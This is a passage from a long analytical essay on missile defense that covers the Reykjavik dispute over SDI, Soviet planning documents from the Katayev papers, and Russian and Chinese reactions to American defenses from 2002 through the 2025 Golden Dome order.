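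| **Testing space-based defenses** | Only in laboratories | Whatever the treaty permits |
| **By the end of 1991** | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| **By the end of 1996** | Eliminate the rest | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| **After ten years** | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defenses, unless both agree otherwise |

The two sides disagreed over what to eliminate by 1996. *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates* reported after the summit that ballistic missiles carried well over 90 percent of the Soviet Union's intercontinental nuclear weapons. The American proposal to eliminate ballistic missiles would have removed nearly all of that force and left both sides their bombers. The disagreement did not stop them for long. Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev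 said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to limit testing to laboratories. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the mention of laboratories on purpose, and Reagan said they had. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), a Soviet record, Gorbachev explained that looser wording would let one country test wherever it liked while claiming to obey the ABM Treaty. The dispute over the broad reading of the treaty made this fear reasonable. Reagan's text allowed whatever the treaty permitted, and he acknowledged during the talks that the two governments disagreed about what that was.

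Reagan said research eventually has to leave the laboratory, and he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. Shultz had already failed to persuade him to trade limits on defenses for cuts in missiles, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*. Edward Rowny, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, recalled that advisers convinced Reagan over lunch that Gorbachev was simply trying to kill the program. Gorbachev denied this. According to the American record, he offered to allow work on mock-ups and prototypes if it stayed in laboratories.

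Reagan asked Gorbachev to give way on a single word as a favor. Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle, and that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test weapons in space while both countries destroyed their missiles. The meeting then ended, according to the State Department.

Reagan and Gorbachev each had a serious reason to refuse. The laboratory rule was stricter than the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, which allowed some experiments in space as long as they did not test a prototype. The rule would also have kept SDI from showing by the early 1990s that a defense could work. Gorbachev had to consider that arms cuts, like a first strike, would leave fewer Soviet missiles for a shield to stop, and that by 1996 the United States might have a tested system ready to deploy. But American missiles would have been cut on the same schedule, making a first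 strike harder.

The word "laboratory" mattered much less than Reagan and Gorbachev thought. The proposed rule confining SDI to the laboratory would have expired in 1996, and Reagan had said in 1983 that the work might not be finished before the end of the century. By then the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without producing an operable system, according to the Center for History and New Media.

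## What do Soviet documents show about how seriously the program was taken?

Soviet leaders publicly called the Strategic Defense Initiative part of a first-strike plan, but their officials also had to decide privately how likely it was to work and how much to spend on responding to it. Records of those decisions are better evidence of what they believed than speeches written for foreign audiences.

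Many of the records come from Vitaly Katayev, the official who wrote in 1986 that the radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty. Katayev designed missiles in Ukraine before joining the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974, where he became deputy head of the defense industry department. He kept diaries, notes of meetings and copies of official documents, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired in 2002, a year after his death. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists 20 boxes of them. Podvig used the papers in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct the Soviet response to SDI.

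Katayev was well placed to follow missile programs and arms talks because he belonged to the "Five", a working group of officials from the military, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the government's Military-Industrial Commission and the Central Committee. He probably saw less of the General Staff's war plans and of what Gorbachev said to his closest advisers. Podvig used memoirs and interviews to fill some of the gaps. He considers cost estimates for Soviet weapons very unreliable, so he judges the scale of a program mainly by whether it produced hardware and flight tests.

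### The scientists' estimate and the industry's plan

Reagan's speech had little immediate effect on Soviet weapons planning. Katayev's papers give the agendas for about 20 meetings of the Military-Industrial Commission in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything linked to the American plan. There was not yet much to discuss, since the United States did not formally establish SDI until January 1984.

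The commission did ask a panel of scientists, officers and industry representatives, chaired by Yevgeny Velikhov, to assess directed-energy weapons, which destroy targets with lasers or other beams. The panel concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to be skeptical, because their own program to develop a missile-defense laser, Terra-3, had ended in 1978 without showing that the laser could stop a warhead.

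These doubts did not hold back the defense industry. Internal reports also recommended more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry's case. On July 15, 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large programs to create the technology for a layered missile defense by 1995, in case the country needed one. The decision did not require deployment.

One program, D-20, covered defenses on the ground. It included a new system for Moscow, the A-135, which was supposed to stop up to 35 Pershing II missiles. Another project, Sambo, would have protected missile silos by using metal rods to destroy warheads just before they hit.

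The other program, SK-1000, covered space and included research on orbiting missile defenses, several anti-satellite weapons, and studies of weapons that could strike the ground from orbit. Soviet officials were accusing the United States of developing this last kind of weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'* reported that in December 1985, five months after the decision, Soviet officials told reporters that Moscow did not plan "Star Wars" research of its own.

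Most of the projects in the two programs had existed before 1985, and SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite program, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably bundled these projects with the response to SDI to get money more reliably. Even some of the new weapons were responses to something other than SDI. For example, the government approved Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket carried by a fighter aircraft, two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon that was not part of SDI.

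Some Soviet political and military leaders worried that missile defenses were destabilizing. Podvig found that their worries had essentially no influence on the 1985 decision, because the defense industry did not normally consider stability when it planned weapons. The Soviet government could therefore sincerely object to an American missile defense while funding research on one of its own. An American who learned of D-20 and SK-1000 might reasonably have concluded that the objections were insincere.

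### The briefing papers for Reykjavik

Four documents from Katayev's collection show what officials were telling Gorbachev just before the 1986 summit. Holloway published translations of them in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. The longest is a set of questions and answers on nuclear and space weapons.

The document rated the two countries about level in ground-based defenses, but put the Soviet Union four to five years behind in research on space-based ones because of its weaker computers, optics and sensors. It did not expect anyone to deploy a full space-based shield until after 2010. It estimated that between 2010 and 2020 an American shield with several layers might stop about 99 percent of warheads, though only in theory. It also acknowledged that, for lack of reliable data, some of its information on American weapons might be "somewhat exaggerated".

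The same document repeats the charge that SDI was part of a first-strike plan. It was a secret paper for the Soviet leadership, so the charge was more than propaganda. But the paper also predicts plenty of warning, because the United States would have to put hundreds of weapons into orbit and Soviet tracking stations would detect them as they arrived.

Gorbachev fought hard at Reykjavik to keep tests in the laboratory, even though the danger seemed distant. One reason given in the briefing papers was that ten years without American tests outside the laboratory would help the Soviet Union catch up in space-based defenses and develop ways to defeat the American ones.

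Podvig (2013) gives another reason, that Gorbachev wanted American help in restraining his own defense industry. The industry was telling him that he could not cut missiles while SDI continued, and it was eager to build a Soviet version. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, similarly argues in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that Gorbachev most feared a launch his own engineers were preparing. This motive is plausible but hard to prove, because Gorbachev is unlikely to have mentioned it in papers that passed through the institutions he hoped to restrain.

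### Cheaper ways to defeat a shield

Two days after the Reykjavik meeting ended, the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry to speed up work on countermeasures. They presented two programs in July 1987, which the leadership approved soon afterwards. Podvig calls these an asymmetric response, and the 1985 programs a symmetric one because they imitated the American effort.

| Program | Approved | Main contents |
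|---|---|---|
| **D-20** | July 1985 | Ground-based defenses of Moscow, other important sites and missile silos |
| **SK-1000** | July 1985 | Space-based defenses, anti-satellite weapons, and most launchers and satellites |
| **Protivodeystviye** ("counteraction") | August 1987 | Missiles better able to survive an attack and get past a shield |
| **Kontseptsiya-R** ("Concept R") | Summer 1987 | Anti-satellite weapons, early-warning satellites and tracking of objects in space |

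Several of the countermeasures targeted the boost phase. New engines would burn out sooner, leaving the defense less time to fire. Rotating the missile would spread a laser's heat around its body, and a heat-absorbing coating would protect it further.

A more elaborate idea was to put several small second stages on one large first stage. An SS-18 would have carried eight, and an SS-24 between five and ten. Once they separated, a defense in orbit would have had to destroy each one while it was still climbing. Soviet engineers thought this design would reduce the missile's payload only slightly.

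For the midcourse phase, the program included decoys, maneuvering warheads, and gliding warheads. The glider in a project called Albatros would have flown mostly in the atmosphere to avoid detection and pass beneath defenses designed to work in space.

The Soviet Union could also attack the satellites that space-based defenses depend on, many of which ground-launched interceptors can reach. One Soviet design, Naryad-V, came from SK-1000 and would have used SS-19 missiles in ordinary silos. Planners at one point discussed deploying as many as a hundred.

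These plans were cheap compared with building a shield, but the difference is easy to overstate. Podvig wrote in 2013 that, by Soviet estimates, technical countermeasures would cost no more than 5 percent as much as the Soviet version of SDI. The figures in his longer study are for Kontseptsiya-R alone, which would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. They leave out the improved missiles, and SK-1000 cost so much partly because it included a giant rocket and a space shuttle.

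The CIA estimated in November 1987 that overwhelming an American shield simply by building more missiles would cost about 73 billion rubles over ten years, twice what it otherwise expected Moscow to spend on such missiles. The Soviet plan avoided much of this cost by relying mostly on proven technology and scheduling many of the changes for the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s.

The Soviet Union never deployed the measures in Protivodeystviye. They were plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Podvig argues that having the plans was enough to give Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty without getting any limit on SDI. When Reagan said he intended to deploy a defense, Gorbachev replied, "I think you're wasting money. I don't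 think it will work."

### The launch of Skif-DM

Soviet engineers began work in 1976 on Skif, an orbiting laser meant to destroy satellites. By 1984 they still had no laser suitable for space, so the ministry in charge ordered a demonstration spacecraft with a laser developed for an aircraft. The decisions of July 1985 brought the first flight forward to 1986, which left time only for a mock-up, called Skif-DM.

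As the launch slipped into 1987, engineers fitted the mock-up with a radar and a low-power laser for tracking, targets to release and follow, and a system for testing how a future laser could vent its exhaust without pushing the station off course. The spacecraft, also known as Polyus, was 37 meters long and weighed about 80 tons. It was too big for the nose of its rocket, Energia, so it rode on the side.

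Gorbachev had just refused to let Reagan test weapons in space, so a Soviet test would have made his position look dishonest. In February 1987 the commission in charge of the flight canceled the release and tracking of targets, along with the experiment that imitated a working laser.

Gorbachev visited the launch site at Baikonur in May. According to Yonas, he first told the crew that there would be no launch, then changed his mind after a briefing from Oleg Baklanov, a leader of the space industry. The Politburo approved the flight at the last moment.

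Energia lifted off on May 15 and worked well. Skif-DM then had to turn around before firing its own engines to reach orbit. According to Astronautics Now, the spacecraft kept rotating after the engines started and fell into the Pacific. Podvig attributes the failure to a software error and thinks losing the spacecraft probably saved Moscow from a serious diplomatic setback. Work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September.

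Some later accounts make Skif-DM sound like a working weapon. Arms Control Wonk's *Polyus Skif* quotes a claim by the space writer Jim Oberg that the spacecraft was believed to have carried a working particle beam. Air & Space magazine's *Soviet Star Wars* makes the better-supported claim that the Soviets were closer than the Americans to fielding a weapon in space, though neither country was close. The Space Review's *Plagiarism in several space history articles*, a later piece by the same writers, calls the spacecraft "a prototype of a prototype".

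### Who was afraid, and of what?

Soviet weapons designers stood to gain from Reagan's program. One analyst at a Soviet institute that studied the United States recalled that enthusiasts "came running with comprehensive projects expecting to be showered with funds". The Albatros glider came from the only missile design bureau that was not then developing an ICBM, and Podvig thinks the bureau used the project to get an ICBM to develop. Such bureaus had an interest in describing SDI as a serious threat, whatever their engineers thought of it.

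Scientists such as Velikhov and Roald Sagdeyev had reached a calmer technical judgment about SDI, and Gorbachev knew it. Sagdeyev later said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" and said they should overcome their obsession with it. Seven months later, he still gave up an agreement at Reykjavik because of it.

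This may be partly because the scientists had addressed only one of the fears. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have neglected Soviet fear of the beam weapons themselves. Decoys and faster rockets can defeat a shield, but they can't protect a city from a laser overhead. Some Soviet officers believed beam weapons could strike command centers almost instantly. One of them, Nikolai Chervov, ran the General Staff department that helped draft arms-control positions.

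Some American experts also thought lasers could do harm on the ground. In May 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, analysts at a defense research company, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could set cities on fire within minutes. The State Department then consulted physicists from the National Academy of Sciences. The physicists judged lasers a poor way to start fires and useless against missile silos, but thought they might damage parked aircraft or submarines in port, or blind people over large areas.

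This makes the Soviet fear of attack from orbit more reasonable than it would seem if silos were the only targets, but it does not make a laser a good first-strike weapon. The physicists advised that American officials could credibly deny any offensive purpose, but Moscow had already refused to rely on such assurances.

### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

A popular account holds that SDI threatened the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford, and that Soviet leaders chose reform and concessions instead. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that the program "may well have pushed them over the edge". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, reportedly called it the greatest sting operation in history.

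The best evidence that Soviet leaders took the program seriously comes from Gorbachev. Shortly before the Reykjavik summit, he warned the Politburo of a new stage in the arms race, according to notes by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev that Holloway quotes. "We will be drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength," he said, adding that the country was already at the limit of its possibilities. Officials had just told him that Soviet computers and sensors were inferior to American ones.

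But this account does not explain Soviet spending well. The most expensive projects began before SDI, most of the others existed only on paper, and Podvig found no evidence that the response to SDI added substantially to the burden of military spending. The timing doesn't fit well either. In Katayev's papers, shifting money to the civilian economy did not become a prominent subject until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. And Gorbachev accepted the INF Treaty once his experts had told him that the shield could be defeated cheaply, so he was not giving in because he couldn't compete.

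Some Americans also argued that a shield would make ballistic missiles look like a bad investment and persuade Moscow to stop buying them. Instead, the Soviet Union started several projects to build missiles that could get past a shield.

Podvig concludes that SDI made arms control harder. Soviet officials would not cut their missiles while SDI had no limits, and the program strengthened those in Moscow who wanted an arms race. He found no sign that Soviet officials ever considered trading strategic forces for limits on SDI, and they were prepared to wait.

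Podvig's account fits less well with Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo. Podvig says the danger of a continuing nuclear buildup worried Gorbachev more than its cost, but Gorbachev also warned about losing an arms race. The offer at Reykjavik to halve strategic weapons fits both accounts. It could have been a concession Gorbachev was willing to make to stop SDI, or something he wanted anyway but could not get his generals to accept while SDI continued. Papers from the defense industry department are also unlikely to show whether American technology shook the leadership's faith in the Soviet system.

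Confidence in countermeasures also explains only part of the Soviet retreat. Westwick notes that Moscow separated SDI from the INF talks in 1987 but kept linking it to cuts in strategic weapons until 1989. By then Gorbachev had replaced many of the officials who insisted on the link, and the United States was reducing its commitment to SDI and moving from beam weapons to small interceptors that could not attack the ground.

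The documents support Podvig's account of spending and the negotiations much better than the popular one. They cannot rule out that SDI added to a broader sense in Moscow that the country was falling behind, but they don't show that this feeling changed any particular decision.

Some Soviet hardliners eventually came to see merit in missile defense for reasons that had little to do with the arms race. Spring's *In Moscow, Hints of Support for Strategic Defense* (1991), a Heritage Foundation paper in favor of SDI, quotes Colonel Viktor Alksnis, a leader of a hard-line faction in the Soviet parliament. In October 1990 Alksnis said he was increasingly inclined to believe the Americans that SDI was mainly a defense against an accidental attack. He also wondered whether the Soviet Union would need its own shield against Iraq.

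## Why do Russia and China object to the defenses built since 2002?

Defending against small attacks was also the official reason for ending the ABM Treaty. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. He said the treaty kept the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue states", the American term for hostile governments such as North Korea's. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

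Bush inherited both the plan and the reason for it. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's defense secretary, concluded that North Korea and Iran could each threaten the United States with missiles within about five years of deciding to. North Korea then fired a three-stage missile over Japan. In 1999 Congress made it American policy to defend the country against "limited ballistic missile attack" as soon as the technology allowed. By 2001, according to Glaser and Fetter, new intelligence assessments had nearly ended official debate about whether the danger was close enough to justify a defense.

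The United States activated the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system in 2004. Its 44 interceptors are at Fort Greely in Alaska and Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, and can defend the whole continent. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* warns that even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm them. Between 1999 and the end of 2023, the interceptors and their prototypes hit the target in 12 of about 20 tests. That rate is close to the 50 percent assumed for country A's interceptors, but controlled tests are a poor guide to performance against an enemy's decoys.

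The system is much smaller than the one President Bill Clinton's administration had proposed, which would have started with 100 interceptors in Alaska and grown to as many as 250 at two sites. Glaser and Fetter were considering that larger plan when they asked whether Russia and China had good reason to worry.

### A running start

Their answer began with a point in Washington's favor. If a small nuclear power has about ten missiles and Russia has 1,000 or more that would survive an attack, a defense could stop nearly all of the small state's missiles and still be useless against Russia's. Some standard Cold War objections to missile defense are also weaker when the opponent is a small state. The United States can outspend such a state ten times over, so it matters less that interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. A small state also has almost no ability to destroy American nuclear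 forces, so it could not save itself by striking first.

Russia had more than 6,000 warheads deployed in 2001, but a surprise attack on its forces at their everyday alert level could have left only about 150. If interceptors work half the time, 100 of them would stop about 50 of those warheads, and 250 would stop about 100, leaving about 50. Fifty nuclear explosions should still deter anyone, but the margin is much thinner than 6,000 warheads suggests. Glaser and Fetter thought an American surprise attack extremely unlikely, but they noted that the United States also judged its own forces by how they would fare in a surprise attack.

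Their other main concern was breakout, which the ABM Treaty's limits on radars had guarded against. A limited system would already include the parts that take longest to build, so it would give the United States a "running start" on a larger one.

Russia could also fear that the United States would connect its shorter-range defenses to the national system. In 1999 the Pentagon's missile-defense office concluded that a planned ship-based interceptor could stop a rogue state's ICBMs if it received data from the national sensors, and that a faster version could stop Russian or Chinese ones. In November 2020 an American destroyer used a later ship-based interceptor to destroy a target that imitated a simple ICBM. The Navy has dozens of ships that could carry the interceptor.

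Russian officers also had less dramatic complaints. They wanted to be able to attack military targets and to end a regional war by firing a few nuclear weapons, and a small shield would interfere with both long before it could protect American cities. Responding would cost money that Russia did not have. The shield would also spoil the appearance of equality with the United States, which mattered to Moscow after a decade of decline.

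Skeptics thought Russia was exaggerating its fears, since it had let much of its nuclear force decay. Glaser and Fetter pointed out that Russia always kept a small force able to survive a surprise attack, struggled to keep a much larger one ready to launch on warning, and was buying a new mobile missile when its army badly needed money. This spending is better evidence than speeches, and it shows that Moscow took an American first strike seriously, though not how much of the worry was about interceptors.

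### China's twenty missiles

China had so few missiles that a defense designed for a small attacker could also work against it. In 2001 it had about 20 ICBMs with one warhead each, and kept them unfueled with the warheads stored separately. The first stage of Clinton's plan would have let the United States fire five interceptors at each missile. If each interceptor worked half the time, there would have been a 53 percent chance that no Chinese warhead got through, even if the United States had not struck first.

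Glaser and Fetter did not think Washington could reassure Beijing by explaining its intentions. A shield large enough to stop several rogue states would look the same to Beijing as one aimed at China. A government that wanted to challenge China would be more likely to build such a shield than one that didn't, so Chinese leaders would have some reason to think worse of American motives. Some Americans encouraged that inference. Stephen Hadley, shortly before he became Bush's deputy national security adviser, wrote that if China kept threatening Taiwan and the United States with missiles, Washington "may simply have no choice" but to build a defense against China. A working shield would make it harder for China to deter the United States from defending Taiwan.

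Glaser and Fetter predicted that China would try to deploy at least as many warheads as the United States had interceptors. This would look excessive if China only wanted to land a few warheads, since some would get past any real defense. But Chinese planners also had to allow for losses in a first strike and a sudden expansion of the defense, and they would want Americans to have no doubt that China's warheads could get through. Glaser and Fetter expected many Americans to mistake the larger force for a sign of aggression. They also thought China would probably enlarge its force somewhat whatever the United States did, which makes their forecast hard to test.

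### What Russia and China built

The day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty banning land-based missiles with several warheads. It later deployed Yars, a mobile missile with several warheads, much as Glaser and Fetter had expected. But its total force kept shrinking after the ABM Treaty ended. Russia signed new treaties with the United States in 2002 and 2010, and the second, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The decline is weak evidence of how Russia felt about missile defense, because much of the Soviet arsenal was wearing out and Moscow could not afford to replace all of it.

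Russia changed the kind of weapon it developed. In March 2018 Putin presented several new ones to the Russian parliament and blamed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Avangard is a glider that separates from its rocket and maneuvers through the upper atmosphere, below the altitude where midcourse interceptors work. Sarmat, a very large ICBM, is supposed to be able to fly over the South Pole and approach the United States from a direction its radars do not cover well. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would avoid missile defenses altogether.

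*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) treats these weapons as a direct response to the end of the treaty. The designs fit that explanation well, since a country that only wanted to replace aging missiles would not need a nuclear torpedo that can cross an ocean. They also suggest that Russia feared future defenses more than existing ones, because 44 interceptors could not have stopped even a badly damaged Russian force.

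Russia also had other reasons to build these weapons. It needed Sarmat to replace the aging SS-18. The Soviet program against SDI already included gliding warheads in 1987, and the bureau that had proposed the Albatros glider went on to develop Avangard. Russian designers, like their Soviet predecessors, stood to benefit from a foreign threat. Putin also gave the speech less than three weeks before a presidential election, and another weapon in it, the air-launched Kinzhal, was of little use against a shield over North America. The withdrawal probably helped these projects win money and approval, but Russia might have built some of them anyway.

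In the first part of its buildup, China reached an estimated 50 to 60 ICBMs by 2015, according to the Pentagon, while the United States had 30 interceptors. That matches the forecast of at least one warhead for every interceptor, but it is far below the 200 ICBM warheads that American intelligence had thought possible by then, according to press reports that Glaser and Fetter cite.

China's arsenal then grew much faster. In 2021 independent researchers found roughly 300 new missile silos in satellite images of northern China. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads of all kinds by 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Over the same period the number of American interceptors rose only from 30 to 44.

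Fourteen more American interceptors cannot by themselves explain China's hundreds of silos, but they are a better explanation when combined with the threat of a first strike. If China had 400 warheads able to reach the United States and an attack destroyed nine-tenths of them, 40 would remain, and the interceptors might stop about half of those. A cautious planner who also expected the defenses to grow could justify a large force this way. But increasingly accurate American weapons, including conventional ones, would have worried the same planner even without missile defenses. China may also want more nuclear options in a war over Taiwan, or simply an arsenal that suits its idea of a great power. Glaser and Fetter had already noticed Chinese strategists moving toward larger and more flexible forces. Beijing has not explained its reasons in detail and says only that it keeps its arsenal at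 the minimum its security requires.

### The order of January 2025

For more than two decades the United States could reply to Russia and China that its shield was small and meant for small attackers. In 2001 Glaser and Fetter wrote that Washington could show the shield was never aimed at China by not enlarging it once China's arsenal had clearly outgrown it. They expected this growth to take two decades or more. By the mid-2020s China's arsenal had reached that size, but President Donald Trump decided to enlarge the shield.

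*The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), the order Trump signed on January 27, 2025, describes the policy since 2002 as staying ahead only of "rogue-nation threats" and accidental or unauthorized launches. Trump replaced this with a policy of defending against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", and told the Pentagon to plan a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The program was soon renamed Golden Dome.

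The plan had to include many orbiting interceptors to destroy missiles in the boost phase, more satellites to track missiles, interceptors for the terminal phase, and weapons that stop missiles without colliding with them. Two of the instructions are directly relevant to the fear of a first strike.

One item on Trump's list called for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch", without specifying how. The phrase could cover striking a North Korean missile as its crew prepares to fire it, or interfering electronically with the launch. But a weapon that can destroy a launcher about to fire can also destroy an idle one. Andropov had to connect Reagan's speech about defenses with a separate program of accurate missiles to argue in 1983 that Washington was planning to disarm the Soviet Union. A Russian official can now point to a single list that includes both attacks on missiles before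 launch and a shield against the rest.

Trump also asked for terminal defenses "postured to defeat a countervalue attack", meaning one on cities and industry rather than on weapons, and for a ranked list of places to protect from such an attack "by nuclear adversaries". By Schelling's reasoning, defending cities weakens an adversary's ability to retaliate, even if it also serves other purposes. Americans can fairly answer that Russia or China might attack cities without having been attacked first. In the order, Trump also promises that the United States will keep a secure retaliatory force, but he gives other countries no such assurance about theirs.

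Russia and China objected to the program together in May 2025, in a joint statement on strategic stability that called it deeply destabilizing. They complained that it denied the connection between offensive and defensive weapons, on which the ABM Treaty had rested. They also criticized the plans for interceptors in orbit and for destroying missiles before launch. Later that month Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, was noticeably milder and called the shield a sovereign matter for the United States. (Russia's separate complaint about American sites in Romania and Poland concerns what their launchers can fire.)

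Trump's order justifies the shield partly by the "next-generation delivery systems" that other major powers have developed. Putin had presented some weapons of this kind as his answer to the previous American shield.

### What the Pentagon is planning

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has described a more modest plan than the order calls for. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, he gave the first public account of how the Pentagon would carry out the order. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect against an attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

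Protecting leaders is one of the less threatening uses of missile defense. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to defend its capital, and leaders who expect to survive an attack have less reason to launch in a hurry. But stopping a rogue state's missiles requires defending the whole country. Golden Dome's first stage also consists largely of the slow work that Glaser and Fetter meant by a running start. The program has already tested its command-and-control network several times, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

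Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how large the finished shield is meant to be. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts the cost of his program at $185 billion over ten. He says that outside analysts do not understand the design, but the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on it, so the office's analysts had to assume a design of their own. The estimates may differ because the Pentagon intends a smaller system, because other parts of the military budget will pay for some of it, or both. If analysts working for Congress cannot tell how large the system will be, Russian and Chinese planners have little choice but to guess, and they have every reason to guess high.

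| | Budget office's model system | Pentagon's program |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | $1.2 trillion over 20 years | $185 billion over 10 years |
| **Interceptors in orbit** | 7,800 | Undecided |
| **Intended to stop** | An attack by a regional power, or a small one by Russia or China | By 2028, a rogue state's attack or a strike on leaders |

Most of the $1.2 trillion is for interceptors in orbit. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* puts the cost of buying them at $723 billion. Without them, the total would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026).

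Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports the budget office's finding that even the more expensive system could "fully engage" only an attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China, and that a full-scale attack by a major power would overwhelm it. An American reader would take this to mean that the system doesn't threaten Russian deterrence, but a Russian planner would notice that Russia might be able to launch only a small attack after an American first strike.

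Interceptors in orbit are the most disputed part of the program, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). They are also the part Russia and China have most reason to dislike, because they could reach missiles rising from deep inside either country.

The interceptors are a long way from deployment. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first of four rounds in a prize competition. That round consisted of ground tests of propulsion and of sending data from sensors to interceptors. In the next round, with flight tests starting in 2027, each team must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force will pay $126 million to every team that succeeds and another $40 million to the first. Guetlein has told Congress that if the interceptors prove unaffordable, "we will not go into production".

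Congress provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025 but has been less willing to fund it since. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, indicated in September 2026 that a second special bill was unlikely. In October, Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* that top senators questioned the shield's cost and effectiveness. In November, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget and demanded an independent cost estimate. Guetlein had warned in August that uncertainty about funding was putting the program at risk, but the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that it had enough money to continue.

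### Does a shield that would fail still provoke?

Russia and China have reason to object to missile defenses despite the expense and technical trouble, because they plan for what those defenses may become. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defense against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, but they argue that Golden Dome is dangerous anyway. Its enormous budget and stated aim of stopping every missile give rivals reason to prepare for a much more capable system.

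Glaser and Fetter had explained how this could happen even if everyone doubted that the shield would work. Deploying it would suggest that the United States believed in it, and Russia would then worry that American leaders might take risks they would otherwise avoid. Russia would therefore want to respond in a way that Washington could not miss. Simple decoys would be enough to get missiles past the shield, but they would not impress Americans who think they can defeat decoys, so visible new missiles would be more persuasive.

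Lamb and Grego also object that boost-phase defenses would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. The boost phase is so short that people would have almost no time to check whether the warning was right. Russia might meanwhile keep more missiles ready to launch. In 1995 its radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and officers activated the case from which President Boris Yeltsin could have ordered retaliation.

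Peters (2026) rejects most of this in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper. He says that leaving the ABM Treaty did not set off an arms race and that there is little evidence of one since Trump's announcement. He argues that American restraint had not held Russia and China back, because both had been adding long-range missiles for years before the announcement. He quotes Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, on the Soviets: "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build."

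Peters has the stronger argument about the size of Russia's arsenal after 2002, and Lamb and Grego have the stronger one about its new kinds of weapon. China's buildup doesn't clearly support either side. It started before Golden Dome, as Peters says, but the United States had already left the treaty and built a shield, so the buildup is weak evidence of how China would respond to American restraint. Russia's behavior over the next few years may be more informative. New START's limits lapsed in February 2026, and Russia can now legally put stored warheads back on its existing missiles, which Lamb and Grego say it could do quickly.

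Peters also doubts that Russian and Chinese complaints are entirely sincere, since both countries are building their own missile defenses. But the Soviet Union repeated the first-strike charge against SDI in secret papers while funding its own shield research, so building defenses may not be a sign that a country's complaints are insincere.

His more original argument is that mutual vulnerability may have suited two superpowers, but the United States now faces two large nuclear rivals, Russia and China, that might act together. They could jointly destroy enough of the American retaliatory force to gain an advantage that neither could gain alone. He concludes that the United States needs more nuclear weapons and better missile defenses to be sure it can strike back.

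This is a problem for American silos and bomber bases, because twice as many attackers can fire twice as many warheads at them. It is much less of a problem for submarines at sea, because extra missiles would not help an attacker find them. The argument also supports a narrower defense than the one Peters wants, with interceptors around silos, bomber bases and command posts instead of cities.

Peters wants to protect the rest of the country for a different reason. He fears that in a regional war Russia or China might fire a handful of nuclear weapons at the United States or an ally, betting that Washington would back down rather than risk its own cities. A good missile defense would force the attacker to fire dozens or hundreds of missiles to land a few. That would invite a devastating reply, so the attacker would probably not fire.

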